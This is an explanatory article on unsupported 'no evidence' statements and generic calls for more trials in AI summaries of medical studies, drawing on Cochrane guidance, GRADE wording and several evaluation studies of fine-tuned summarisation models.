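# Unsupported "no evidence" statements and generic conclusions in AI summaries of medical studies

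## What "no evidence" means in a medical review, and how a summary can get it wrong

Language models can write short summaries of several medical studies for a doctor or a patient. Some of these summaries include a claim of insufficient evidence for a treatment, or a closing call for further trials, that is unsupported by the studies. These errors are hard to spot because human reviewers routinely write the same sentences, often with good reason.

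*Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials* (Ramprasad, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) describes TrialsSummarizer, a prototype that retrieves trials matching a query and summarizes them. In one small example, Marshall, a doctor with long experience of evidence-based medicine, queried it about the antiviral drug oseltamivir for patients with influenza. According to the summary, the drug reduces the risk of adverse events in adults and children, and there is no consensus on the most effective dosage. Marshall checked the trial information that the model had received. The results did tend to show fewer adverse events, but he found no stated uncertainty about dosage. The paper calls the dosage claim "harder to verify", which is fair, since trials that used different doses without comparing them might justify some remark about dose. But a doctor who read only the summary would come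 away with a question about dosing that did not come from the trials.

### Trials, reviews and Cochrane

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to a treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, so that later differences between the groups probably come from the treatment. The standard parts of a trial's question are the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO), though review abstracts mostly leave the comparison unstated. *The patient is more dead than alive* (Otmakhova, Verspoor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of whether acupuncture (the intervention) lowers pressure in the eye (the outcome) in patients with glaucoma (the population). These parts matter because a lack of evidence is always a lack of evidence about something in particular. If a painkiller had fifty good trials behind it for back pain in adults and none for back pain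 in children, "there is no evidence for this drug" would be right about children but badly wrong about adults.

One trial seldom settles a question, so researchers write systematic reviews. They decide in advance which studies will qualify, search for all that do, judge how far to trust each one, and draw a conclusion from the whole set, often by pooling the numbers statistically in a meta-analysis. Cochrane (2024), an international organisation that produces such reviews of health care and publishes a handbook on how to write them, lists the first of these steps among the features that distinguish a systematic review from a narrative one.

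The abstract of a Cochrane review includes a short passage headed "authors' conclusions", which covers the implications for practice and research. *Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026) points out that some readers have access only to the abstract. *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (Wallace, Saha and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the conclusions are a critical summary, in which the reviewers should weigh the strengths and weaknesses of the trials and see through any "spin" in the trial authors' accounts. The passage can therefore contain judgements that appear in none of the trial reports. These judgements are valuable in a review, but they become a problem when a model learns to write by imitating the passage.

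### No studies, inconclusive studies, no effect

"There is no evidence that this treatment works" can mean different things. If reviewers look for trials of a nasal spray for migraine in children under six and find none, they have learned nothing about whether the spray helps or harms.

In other cases, studies exist but do not settle the question. They may be few, small, badly run or in conflict with one another. A Cochrane review of medical cannabis for insomnia, for example, found the evidence too uncertain to determine whether cannabis improves sleep or daytime functioning. Otmakhova and colleagues note that evidence can be inconclusive even when every trial has a statistically significant result, if the results point in opposite directions.

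Sometimes the studies show that a treatment makes no worthwhile difference. An updated Cochrane review found no meaningful benefit for pain from ergonomic interventions at work. Cochrane's headline for it begins "Little evidence that common workplace ergonomics help", which a reader could easily take to mean that the question has not been studied enough. If a review's own headline can obscure the difference between missing evidence and evidence of no benefit, it is no surprise that a language model's summary does too.

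*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a one-page note by the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), is the classic warning against confusing the two. By convention, researchers call a difference "significant" when the P value is below 5%. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatments were equally effective. Trials that miss the threshold are labelled "negative", and readers conclude that the treatments do not differ. Altman and Bland argue that these trials have usually shown only an absence of evidence of a difference, because they were too small to find one. They cite an analysis of 71 trials from 1978–79 with P values above 10%. Only 30% of those trials had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness between the treatments.

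Their example is a trial comparing octreotide with sclerotherapy for bleeding from enlarged veins. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation in their report suggested they needed 1,800. With 100, they had a 5% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference they cared about was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

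Cumpston and colleagues tell Cochrane reviewers to conclude "no effect" only when the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude a meaningful difference in either direction. Some large reviews meet this standard. Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, describes cases with many patients and no detectable difference, where reviewers can conclude that for practical purposes a treatment "does not work" and that more studies of its effectiveness are unnecessary. Calling for further trials in such a case would misrepresent the evidence, even if it sounds modest.

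Confusing these states can harm patients in several ways. Altman and Bland's example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials of this kind of treatment had reached significance, but the pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Because so many results were non-significant, doctors took a long time to recognize the drug's value, and presumably some patients died in the meantime who would have lived with it. Conversely, if a summary presents a clear finding of no benefit as "insufficient evidence", a patient may keep paying for a useless treatment and enduring its side effects in the hope that the next trial will show it works. And "no evidence of harm" is falsely reassuring when nobody has studied the possible harm.

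Readers cannot be relied on to check. Cochrane's chief executive, Soares-Weiser, writes in *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* that tens of thousands of people now reach Cochrane's plain-language summaries through AI platforms, and that many of them do not click through to the original.

### What reviewers are supposed to write

Most current guidance on wording comes from GRADE, a system for rating how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. It rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) lists five considerations behind a rating: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistency between them, indirectness (studies of somewhat different patients or outcomes), imprecision, and publication bias.

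Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, turned this into standard sentences after workshops and a survey of 110 people who produce or use reviews. They name "insufficient evidence" and "no evidence to support" among the phrases that can confuse readers. Their remedy is to make every sentence carry two things, the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. For a treatment X that might reduce some outcome, the recommended forms include these:

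| Certainty | Moderate effect | Trivial effect or none |
|---|---|---|
| High | X reduces the outcome | X results in little to no difference in the outcome |
| Moderate | X probably reduces the outcome | X probably results in little to no difference in the outcome |
| Low | X may reduce the outcome | X may result in little to no difference in the outcome |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on the outcome | The same sentence |

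The scheme is clearer than the old phrases, but its wording for low-certainty results is easy to misread. Santesso and colleagues give the example of a treatment that raises quality of life by 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 2.3. The smallest change that matters is one point. The certainty is low, so they write that the treatment may have little to no effect. But the interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and a real harm, so by Cumpston and colleagues' rule the result does not show that the treatment has no effect. Only the word "may" expresses that doubt, and a summariser that drops it turns an inconclusive result into a finding of no effect. Even when the word is kept, some survey respondents complained that it was vague and could just as well mean "may or may not".

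In the handbook, Cumpston and colleagues also tell reviewers to avoid general statements such as "More research is needed", which are of little use to people deciding what research to do. Reviewers should instead specify the gap, such as a subgroup of patients that nobody has studied, an outcome that was not recorded in trials, or a source of bias that a better trial could avoid.

Research on automatic summaries uses coarser categories. Otmakhova and colleagues label each summary for direction (positive effect, negative effect or no effect) and, separately, for strength of claim, which ranges from a strong claim down to "no evidence". Their "no evidence" label applies both when studies are missing and when studies exist but are too poor or too contradictory to support a conclusion. From here on, "no-evidence statement" covers both cases. A no-effect statement, by contrast, can be made with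 confidence, for example when there is strong evidence that acupuncture and sham acupuncture do not differ. Otmakhova and colleagues tell the two apart by checking whether "probably" fits. It fits in a no-effect statement ("the supplement probably has no effect on growth") but not in a no-evidence statement, which already expresses how certain the writer is. Some of their annotators struggled with the distinction even with written instructions.

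### The two failures

A no-evidence statement is unsupported if a reader could not derive it from the source studies, meaning the trial reports or abstracts that the model received. If a model receives five tiny trials with conflicting results, its summary can properly describe the evidence as inconclusive, even though no single abstract contains that statement. The oseltamivir claim is unsupported because Marshall found nothing in the inputs that expressed doubt about the dose. In the same prototype's summary on ivermectin for COVID-19, one sentence reported fewer hospital admissions and deaths with the drug, and the next reported insufficient evidence for those same effects. Both sentences cannot be right about one set of trials, and Ramprasad and colleagues observe that a user cannot tell whether they came from the same parts of the input.

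A generic conclusion is a sentence that would fit almost any review. When Marshall asked about mirtazapine for depression, the model summarised the drug's effect accurately and then added that adequate, well-designed trials were needed. The added sentence mentions no population, intervention or outcome, so a user can't trace it to a particular part of the input and would have to read all of it to check the claim.

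A generic conclusion can be supported, since a trial's own report may include a call for larger studies. It can also be consistent with what human reviewers concluded. Wallace and colleagues print the conclusions of a Cochrane review on inhaled antibiotics for cystic fibrosis beside a generated summary, and both include a call for more trials. The reviewers want longer trials, to find out whether the benefit lasts and how much antibiotic-resistant organisms matter. The generated summary has a call for further trials of long-term safety and efficacy, and then for others on morbidity and mortality, which would suit nearly any drug for a chronic disease. It also overstates the treatment's benefit, changing the reviewers' "probably improves lung function" to a flat statement that the antibiotics "are effective".

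### Support from the studies and agreement with the reviewers

A generated summary can be compared with the conclusion that human reviewers published, called the reference summary here. This comparison shows whether the two agree, but not whether the source studies support the generated summary. An invented example shows the difference.

Four trials test a breathing exercise for adults with mild asthma. All four abstracts report fewer attacks and mention no problems with the methods. The human reviewers read the full papers, find that three of the trials excluded dropouts from the analysis, and conclude that there is insufficient evidence. A model that has seen only the abstracts also writes "there is insufficient evidence". Its statement agrees with the reference summary but is unsupported, because nothing in the abstracts justifies it. A second model writes that the exercise reduces attacks,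 which matches the abstracts but contradicts the reviewers.

In this case, the first summary is better for the patient. But a model that writes the sentence by default would also write it about four sound trials, and if summaries are scored on agreement with the reviewers, the model gets full credit here for matching them by chance.

Research papers do not always distinguish between agreement with a review's published conclusion and agreement with the inputs, and "factual" can mean either. Wallace and colleagues asked doctors to rate "factuality", meaning agreement with the reference summary. Otmakhova and colleagues also compared each generated summary with the published conclusion, while Marshall's check on oseltamivir used the inputs. Agreement with the published conclusion can also be hard to judge. Wallace and colleagues report that their raters differed most often over reviews that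 described a lack of reliable evidence but hinted cautiously at some benefit. If the generated summary mentioned only the lack of evidence, it was unclear whether to mark it as a perfect match or penalise it for missing the hint.

### Where the models learned to write this way

Much of the research on these errors uses two collections of published reviews. Wallace and colleagues assembled 4,528 Cochrane reviews, each with the titles and abstracts of its trials, about ten per review on average. A model is trained to write the authors' conclusions, which average 75 words. DeYoung and colleagues released the other collection, MS^2, in 2021. It is larger and looser, with about 20,000 systematic reviews and 470,000 studies. The model receives a review's background section and the abstracts of up to 25 studies that the review cites, and it is again trained to write the conclusion from the review's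 abstract.

Researchers use such collections to fine-tune models that already handle general English. They train a model further on pairs of source studies and reference summaries so that its output comes to resemble the references. The model that produced the oseltamivir summary was fine-tuned this way on the Cochrane collection. The asthma example shows the risk of this training. When reviewers base a verdict of "insufficient evidence" on full papers but the model is given only abstracts, training rewards the model for stating a conclusion it cannot derive from them.

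A prompted model is a general-purpose model that is asked to summarise studies without being trained for that task. Chatbots work this way, and they are what most members of the public use. Soares-Weiser cites a British poll of 2,000 people in which one in seven used AI chatbots for health advice instead of seeing their GP. A prompted model has not been fine-tuned on the closing sentences of Cochrane reviews, though its general training text probably included many of them. An error rate from fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence about chatbots, which need separate tests.

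## Expert comparison of summaries from models trained on reviews

The clearest early counts of these errors come from two studies in which people compared generated summaries with human reviewers' published conclusions. Wallace and colleagues (2020) tested models fine-tuned on Cochrane reviews, and Otmakhova and colleagues (2022) tested models fine-tuned on MS^2. The summaries were fluent and mostly on topic, but in most of them the findings differed from those the reviewers had reported.

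### Five systems and 100 Cochrane reviews

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a 2019 language model that generates one text from another, on 3,619 Cochrane reviews. BART can process only 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input. Ten trial abstracts of average length come to about 2,450 words, so the models' input often included only part of the evidence. The input began with the trial titles, followed by sentences from the beginnings and ends of the abstracts, up to the token limit.

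The system had five versions. One baseline was trained to summarise news articles and then fine-tuned on Cochrane reviews. The other baseline was also trained to write abstracts for about 60,000 full trial reports. The remaining three had the same training as the second baseline but received inputs with key passages marked up, large and well-conducted trials placed first, or both.

A doctor hired through a freelancing site judged 500 summaries, one from each of the five systems for each of 100 reviews, without knowing which system had written which. The doctor first saw only the generated summary and scored its relevance to the review's title out of 3 and its fluency out of 5. The doctor then saw the reference summary and scored how closely the two agreed on the key conclusions, from 1 to 5.

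The two baselines each produced 100 summaries, of which 96 and 98 got full marks for relevance, and 90 and 97 scored at least 4 for fluency. Only 40 and 34 scored at least 4 for factual agreement, the range that Wallace and colleagues call moderate to strong. Marking up the inputs raised the number to 54. The gap in factual agreement between the two baselines is too small to show that the extra training lowered it.

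Readers could therefore tell almost nothing about whether a summary was right from how well it was written. The hiring process suggests that people miss these errors even when they have a reference summary to compare against. Three candidates with medical training first scored a pilot set of 50 summaries. Wallace and colleagues rejected two of them for giving high scores to everything, including summaries that blatantly disagreed with the reference. Those two may have been careless, but an ordinary reader has no reference to check.

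The scores don't distinguish between types of error. Some of the low-scoring summaries may have wrongly reported "insufficient evidence", and others overstated a benefit, but Wallace and colleagues give no count of either.

### Is "lack of evidence" a match?

Marshall, the co-author who later checked the oseltamivir summary, scored some of the same summaries. His agreement with the hired doctor was measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their ratings of factual agreement matched reasonably well on the 10 pilot reviews, with a kappa of 0.535, but the kappa was only 0.04 on a second sample of 10 reviews.

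This very low agreement partly reflects how generously each doctor scored. Marshall's scores on the second sample averaged 1.62 points higher than the hired doctor's. If one rater gives three summaries 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, they rank the summaries identically, but their weighted kappa is zero. Wallace and colleagues found that the two doctors broadly agreed about which systems did better. The ranking of the systems is therefore more trustworthy than the counts of 40 and 34, which depend on one strict rater's scores. More summaries would probably have passed with Marshall's scoring.

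Marshall reviewed the cases where the two scores differed by at least two points and judged most of the differences reasonable. This is only mildly reassuring, because he was reviewing disagreements with his own scores. The most common disagreement was over reviews that hint at a benefit despite weak evidence, which directly concerns no-evidence statements.

In an invented example, reviewers of a herbal remedy for migraine write that there is no reliable evidence that it works, although two small trials suggest fewer attacks. The model writes that there is insufficient evidence to support the remedy. An expert comparing the two has to judge how well they agree.

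One doctor could reasonably call the generated summary a perfect match because it conveys the reviewers' main message, that nobody should rely on these trials. GRADE's wording for very low certainty also supports leaving out the hint, since it is the same whichever direction of effect the results suggest. And the hint could do harm if it led a patient to replace a proven drug with the remedy.

Another doctor could reasonably mark the summary down. The reviewers chose to mention the two trials. "It may help" means something different from "nobody knows" to a patient who has tried everything else, or to a funder deciding which remedy to test next. GRADE also has wording for low-certainty evidence of a benefit, which is "may reduce". As in the asthma example, lenient scoring would reward a model that writes "insufficient evidence" by default.

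Who is right depends on how much weight the reviewers meant the hint to carry, which a 75-word conclusion may not reveal. The strict answer is more useful for counting false no-evidence statements, because lenient scoring hides some of them. The model's summary in the migraine example loses some information about how strong the evidence is, but it does not contradict the reviewers about what the remedy does. A single score from 1 to 5 can't record that distinction. Wallace and colleagues suggested that future raters might judge strength of evidence and direction separately.

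### Five levels of strength

Otmakhova and colleagues did separate them. They examined two models that DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues had trained in *MS2* (2021), the paper that introduced the collection. One, a smaller version of BART, read each study separately, together with the review's background section. The other, LED, was designed for long inputs and read the background and all the studies as one text. Otmakhova's team compared 100 summaries from each model with the published conclusions.

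The judgements were all yes or no. A summary was factually correct only if it matched the reference on population, intervention, outcome, and the direction and strength of the claim. A summary about painkillers in general would fail if the review was about paracetamol. Otmakhova and colleagues argue that small errors are more dangerous in practice than large ones. A doctor will notice a summary on the wrong subject, but may miss a slight change of patient group or certainty and apply the conclusion where it doesn't hold.

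They sorted strength of claim into five levels:

| Level | How a writer expresses it |
|---|---|
| Strong claim | Emphatic words such as "remarkable", or an appeal to high-quality evidence |
| Moderate claim | A plain statement, such as that warming up before an operation improves a trainee's performance |
| Weak claim | "May", "it appears that", or "there is initial evidence" |
| No evidence | "There is insufficient evidence to support", and similar phrases |
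| No claim | A description of the review or its question, with no finding |

These levels describe how certain the wording sounds and don't correspond to GRADE ratings. In GRADE, a plain "X reduces the outcome" signals high certainty, but here it counts as a moderate claim.

The results were poor:

| Share of summaries correct | BART | LED |
|---|---|---|
| Population, intervention and outcome | 45% | 40% |
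| Direction | 77% | 75% |
| Strength of claim | 45% | 44% |
| All of the above ("factually correct") | 9% | 8% |
| Factually correct and free of language errors | 3% | 4% |

Five other annotators, one of them a medical professional, repeated the judgements on 40 summaries. On average they agreed with Otmakhova about strength of claim in 84% of cases and about overall factual correctness in 94%. Kappa for factual correctness across all six annotators was 0.86, far higher than for the two doctors in 2020, presumably because a yes-or-no question about one feature is easier to answer consistently than a question about overall agreement. Just over half of the reviews had several findings, and if the generated summary had only one, Otmakhova compared it with the closest one in the review, which made the matching generous.

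The figures for direction are misleadingly good compared with the others. They cover only the pairs in which both the model and the reviewers made a claim, about 62 for BART and 55 for LED. Most reviews in that group reported a positive effect, and the models' summaries nearly always did too. In about a quarter of LED's pairs, the summary reported a positive effect where the reviewers had reported no effect, and LED produced no no-effect statements in the group. In one case, the reviewers pooled trials of infant formula with added fatty acids and found no clear long-term benefit or harm for preterm babies, but the generated summary described the supplement as safe and beneficial.

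### No-evidence statements in place of findings

For both models, the most common error in strength of claim was a "no evidence" statement where the reviewers had made a moderate or weak claim. LED's summaries also often contained no claim at all.

In one example, the reviewers concluded that surgery remains the gold standard for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. According to the generated summary, there was insufficient evidence to determine which treatments give the lowest recurrence rates and the best cosmetic results. A patient who read it might think the choice of treatment hardly matters. In another example, the reviewers studied how older people experience constipation and found that it harms their physical and mental well-being and their social lives. The model wrote that there was insufficient evidence on "the use of laxatives or laxatives", a question the reviewers had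 not asked.

Otmakhova and colleagues found that confusions between a moderate claim and no evidence or no claim were more common than errors of one level, such as a weak claim in place of a moderate one. If the errors came from slight misjudgments of the evidence, most should be only one level off. The pattern suggests that something other than the strength of the studies often triggered the "insufficient evidence" sentence, although it doesn't identify what.

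The researchers also counted stock phrases across the whole test set. "There is insufficient evidence to support" appeared in 25% of BART's summaries and 19% of LED's. "The results of this systematic review suggest" appeared in 15% of BART's and 14% of LED's. The garbled phrase "The is the first systematic review" began 12% of LED's summaries but only 2% of BART's. At least 55% of all summaries contained one of the stock phrases they had identified.

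Reviewers often do conclude that the evidence is insufficient, so counting phrases that say so does not measure how often the models are wrong. DeYoung and colleagues had two annotators label the main finding in a random sample of 150 test reviews. Seventeen of the reviews' conclusions contained no statement about effectiveness, and the annotators labelled 39 of the other 133 (29%) "insufficient". BART's rate of 25% for one such phrase is not far from that figure, but the models frequently gave this verdict for the wrong reviews.

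In the same exercise, DeYoung and colleagues also labelled the generated summaries. Only 11 of the 133 received the no-evidence label ("insufficient"), whereas the reviewers had reached that verdict in 39 reviews. For 19 of those 39, the generated summary reported a positive effect. Of the 94 reviews with a definite finding, only 6 had a generated summary labelled "insufficient". On these numbers, the main problem was overstated findings rather than unsupported "no evidence" statements.

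This is hard to reconcile with the later results. If a quarter of BART's summaries contained "There is insufficient evidence to support", a random sample of 133 should have included about 33 of them, and chance would very rarely reduce that to 11. The two teams may have used different versions of the output or labelled the same kind of summary differently. An example from DeYoung and colleagues shows how the labels could differ. Reviewers of acupuncture for low back pain had found moderate evidence that it works better than no treatment, and strong evidence that it does no better than sham acupuncture. In the generated summary, a statement that there is insufficient evidence to support acupuncture is followed by "limited evidence for the effectiveness of acupuncture" in the short term. An annotator who has to choose one main finding could choose either statement. Otmakhova and colleagues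 therefore have good evidence that false no-evidence statements occurred and were a leading error in their sample, but how common they were in these models is less certain.

### Summaries that restate the question

Otmakhova and colleagues then looked at where the summaries' content came from. The background section was supposed to tell the model what question the review addressed, but 91% of BART's summaries and 85% of LED's closely resembled that section, usually because the model had reworded the sentence stating the review's aim.

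One review examined clinical results after surgeons used different scaffolds to partly replace the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. The reviewers concluded that the scaffolds brought significant and encouraging improvements. BART's output described it as the first systematic review of clinical outcomes after meniscectomy using different scaffolds, and LED's was nearly the same. Neither output contains a finding, and both wrongly give the operation as meniscectomy, which means removing the cartilage.

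The copying shows up across the whole test set. On a standard measure of shared two-word sequences, BART's summaries scored 23 against the background sections and 9 against the conclusions they were meant to reproduce.

Only 34% of BART's summaries and 30% of LED's included any detail from the studies themselves, and in most of these cases the detail caused a mistake. For example, the summary for a review of companion robots was about one robotic cat. Otmakhova and colleagues found useful information from the studies in just four of BART's 100 summaries and two of LED's.

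About 80% of the reviews asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a treatment improves some outcome. A model can produce a plausible conclusion to such a review without using the studies, by rewording the question and adding a verdict. Both "there is insufficient evidence to support" the treatment and a claim that it is effective fit almost any treatment, which may be why the same models made both kinds of error.

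Fewer than 4% of the summaries contained incorrect details that Otmakhova and colleagues could not trace to either the background or the studies. Researchers often measure "hallucination" by looking for such invented details, and by that measure the models did very well, even though more than 90% of their summaries were factually wrong.

The count of invented details misses false no-evidence statements. To make the count, a checker looks in the input for the people, treatments, outcomes and numbers mentioned in the summary. In the skin-cancer summary, these are the disease, the treatments, recurrence and appearance, which all belong to the subject of the review, so a model can pick them up from the question. The error is in the word "insufficient", which expresses a judgement about all the studies together and can't be checked against a single passage. To catch it, a checker has to read the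 studies, decide whether they answer the question, and compare that answer with the summary, which takes far more work and some medical knowledge.

### What agreement with a published conclusion can show

These older results come from fine-tuned models with at most a few hundred million parameters, which was small even for 2022. The comparison also has limits that would apply to any model.

One limit is that people don't always agree about what the reviewers meant. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, adapted the 2022 questions to six systems fine-tuned on Cochrane reviews. Two annotators with undergraduate biomedical training judged the strength of claim in generated summaries and references. They chose the same level 90% of the time for the generated summaries (kappa 0.77), but only 54% of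 the time for the human-written references (kappa 0.30).

The test covered only 20 reviews, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the difference makes sense, because generated summaries tend to be blunt and these systems reused stock phrases heavily, while reviewers qualify their conclusions in ways that are hard to fit into a few levels. Direction was easier to label, and the annotators agreed on it in 90% of the references. Some of the mismatches in strength that Otmakhova and colleagues counted may therefore reflect doubtful labels for the reviewers' conclusions. Such labels could easily explain a weak claim mistaken for a moderate one, but they are a less convincing explanation for the skin-cancer summary, where the reviewers had named a gold standard.

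A more basic limit is that the reviewers' conclusion may not follow from what the model received. Otmakhova and colleagues describe a review of whether salmeterol, an asthma drug, increases the risk of death. The studies in it did not mention deaths. They reported side effects that can be fatal, and the reviewers used medical knowledge to connect the two. A model that wrote that there was insufficient evidence about deaths would have described its input fairly but still been counted as wrong. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Otmakhova and colleagues allowed for such cases in their counts. Wallace and colleagues did not check the summaries against the trial abstracts. Otmakhova and colleagues traced details back to the studies, but did not judge whether the studies supported each verdict.

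Judging summaries against the abstracts of the source studies can give very different results from judging them against the reviewers' conclusions. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (Hsu, Mei and Wang, 2025), raters with postgraduate degrees in biomedical fields used the abstracts. They rated both generated summaries and the results and conclusions that Cochrane's human reviewers had written. The human text scored 2.30 out of 5 for factuality, while every set of generated summaries scored higher, between 2.62 and 3.27.

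The ratings do not show that the Cochrane reviewers were less accurate than the models. The raters checked each text against ten randomly chosen abstracts, one at a time, and asked whether it accurately reflected the key claim of each. A reviewer who rightly discounts a badly run trial will score poorly on that question. The models also had an advantage because their input was a list of one-sentence claims taken from the studies. A summary that repeats such claims can therefore score well against individual abstracts but poorly when compared with a review that weighed the claims.

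Researchers still judge much stronger models against Cochrane conclusions. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) split each generated conclusion into single facts, and two doctors judged whether the Cochrane review supported each fact, contradicted it or did neither. The doctors agreed only moderately, even on single facts (kappa = 0.519). Judging the conclusions is still difficult, but the typical errors have changed. One of the failures Jung and colleagues describe is that models overstate the certainty of evidence rated "very uncertain".

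## Repeated phrases and their origin in the training text

Otmakhova and colleagues found one stock phrase about insufficient evidence in a fifth to a quarter of the summaries from models fine-tuned on MS^2. Some models fine-tuned on Cochrane reviews repeat phrases much more often. Wang and colleagues searched the output of six such systems for long repeated phrases, then looked for the same phrases in the trial abstracts and in the human-written conclusions the systems had learned from.

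### Eight identical words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" is an 8-gram. All six systems summarised the same 470 Cochrane reviews. The table gives the most common 8-gram in each set of summaries, and the last column gives the approximate number of summaries each percentage represents.

| Writer | Commonest 8-gram | Share of summaries | Number out of 470 |
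|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | the conclusions of the review once assessed. | 1.5% | 7 |
| LED-base-16k | there is insufficient evidence to support or refute | 9.4% | 44 |
| ITTC-1 | there is insufficient evidence to support the use | 18.7% | 88 |
| BART-large | there is insufficient evidence to support the use | 22.8% | 107 |
| SciSpace | there is insufficient evidence to support the use | 55.5% | 261 |
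| BART (baseline) | there is insufficient evidence from randomised controlled trials | 59.1% | 278 |
| ITTC-2 | there is insufficient evidence to support the use | 65.1% | 306 |

ITTC-2 therefore wrote the same eight words about some 306 different reviews, while the most common eight-word phrase in the reviewers' own conclusions appeared in about 7. The human phrase, which counts the full stop as its eighth word, looks like part of a standard notice that some trials still await assessment, rather than a finding. The difference grows with the length of the phrase. Human conclusions almost never share a run of ten words, but in some systems more than 80% of the summaries contained a ten-word run that also occurred in another summary by the same system.

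Most of the repeated phrases state the direction or strength of a finding, so a system that reuses them is also reusing conclusions. Repeating only connecting words would be dull but harmless.

The counts don't show how many of the 306 verdicts were wrong, but the human ratings are some indication. Wang and colleagues ranked the six systems by how closely their strength of claim matched the reviewers'. LED, which repeated itself least, came first. SciSpace, the BART baseline and ITTC-2 came fourth, fifth and sixth, the same order as in the table. Six systems with about 100 rated summaries each are too few to prove much. ITTC-2, which repeated itself most, ranked first for fluency. It also came second in the combined votes of five raters, who compared pairs of summaries and chose the one closer to the reviewers' conclusion.

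One team built both ITTC-1 and ITTC-2 by fine-tuning the same base model on the same reviews. The model can give selected parts of the input "global attention", which connects them directly to the whole text. In ITTC-1 the team gave it to markers around key medical terms, and in ITTC-2 to the terms themselves. The rate of the most common phrase was 18.7% in one and 65.1% in the other. So the training text alone does not determine how often a model uses a stock phrase, and how the model is set up to process its input can apparently matter a great deal.

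The repeated wording seems to come from the training text. Almost none of the long repeated n-grams appeared in the trial abstracts, while up to 90% of them appeared in the conclusions used for training. Copying from the abstracts therefore doesn't explain the repetition, though the phrases' absence from the abstracts doesn't by itself make the statements unsupported. A smaller share of SciSpace's repetition could be traced to the training conclusions, and the rest may come from the general text on which its base model was first trained.

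Wang and colleagues also compared how often 7-grams occurred in different sets of summaries. The patterns were very similar in the training and test conclusions, but some phrases were up to 500 times as frequent in the BART baseline's output as in the training conclusions. Since no phrase can appear in more than 100% of summaries, one that became 500 times as frequent can have appeared in at most 0.2% of the training conclusions. In a training set the size of Wallace and colleagues' (3,619 reviews), that is about seven reviews. Phrases that are rare in the training text can evidently become common in the output.

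### How often reviewers reach the same verdict

Human reviewers often reach the same conclusion, though they seldom state it in the same eight words. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* (Clarke, Clarke and Clarke, 2011) classified the conclusions of all 852 new and updated reviews that Cochrane published in twelve monthly issues from February 2010. In 494 of them (58.0%), the reviewers found the evidence for an intervention insufficient to support or refute its use. In 413 (48.5%), they judged at least one intervention effective. These groups total 907, so at least 55 reviews reached both conclusions. A summary of one of those reviews that reported only the insufficient evidence would leave out an intervention the reviewers judged effective.

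Other counts differ widely, mainly because researchers define a conclusive review differently. In *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries*, Banić, Fidahić and colleagues (2022) sorted 4,360 of Cochrane's summaries for lay readers into nine categories and reported that 80% had no conclusive message. Their category counts could also support a figure of 90%, because only 425 summaries fell into the three categories for an unqualified message (the treatment works, it doesn't work or does harm, or the treatments are equal). In *Conclusiveness, readability and textual characteristics of plain language summaries*, Bralić, Mijatović and colleagues (2024) used a machine-learning tool on 8,638 such summaries and classed 8.4% as conclusive. But *Conclusiveness of Cochrane Reviews on Nursing Interventions for Patients with Cancer* reports that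 earlier studies had found between 45% and 80% of Cochrane reviews conclusive.

The call for more research explains much of the gap. Banić and colleagues classed a review with a positive result as "inconclusive" if its authors wanted more research. They put 768 summaries in that category, partly for that reason and partly because the evidence was weak. The nursing study counts a review as conclusive if one treatment proves better or the two prove equivalent, even if more research may still be needed. Banić and colleagues found no eligible studies in only 438 reviews, or 10% of the total, so most of the reviews without a firm message did have studies to summarise.

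Clarke and colleagues' 58% is the most relevant figure here because they coded the same passage that the Cochrane models learn to write. If the 470 test reviews resembled theirs, about 273 would contain a verdict of insufficient evidence on some intervention. The figure of 306 is not wildly higher, but a plausible total can include many verdicts that the reviewers did not give. Suppose a model ignored the trials and wrote "insufficient evidence" for a random 58% of reviews. It would match the reviewers on this point 51% of the time, and in 24% of all reviews it would give the verdict where they had not. A model that always wrote it would match them 58% of the time, so a model that can get nothing useful from the trials would match the reviewers most often by always writing the most common verdict.

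A model would gain less on MS^2 by always concluding that the evidence is insufficient. Among the MS^2 conclusions that make a definite statement about effectiveness, DeYoung and colleagues labelled only 29% as "insufficient", so that verdict would usually be wrong.

### Physics, news and the Apple Watch

If models learned the stock phrase from medical reviews, it should also appear in summaries on subjects where it makes no sense. Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues (2022) found that it does in *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*. "However, there is insufficient evidence to" appeared in 1,086 of 6,440 summaries of scientific papers, or about 17%. One physics summary calls something an effective solution in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and then reports insufficient evidence "to support or refute the use of lattice simulations". The ivermectin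 summary from TrialsSummarizer combines the same two incompatible verdicts. A news summary reports that the Apple Watch is going on sale, but that there is "a lack of evidence to support its decision" to offer it through online orders.

Nobody had run trials of whether the Apple Watch should be available online, so the article discussed neither evidence nor a lack of it. Because the mistake is obvious, these cases strongly suggest that a model can produce a "no evidence" verdict without weighing any evidence.

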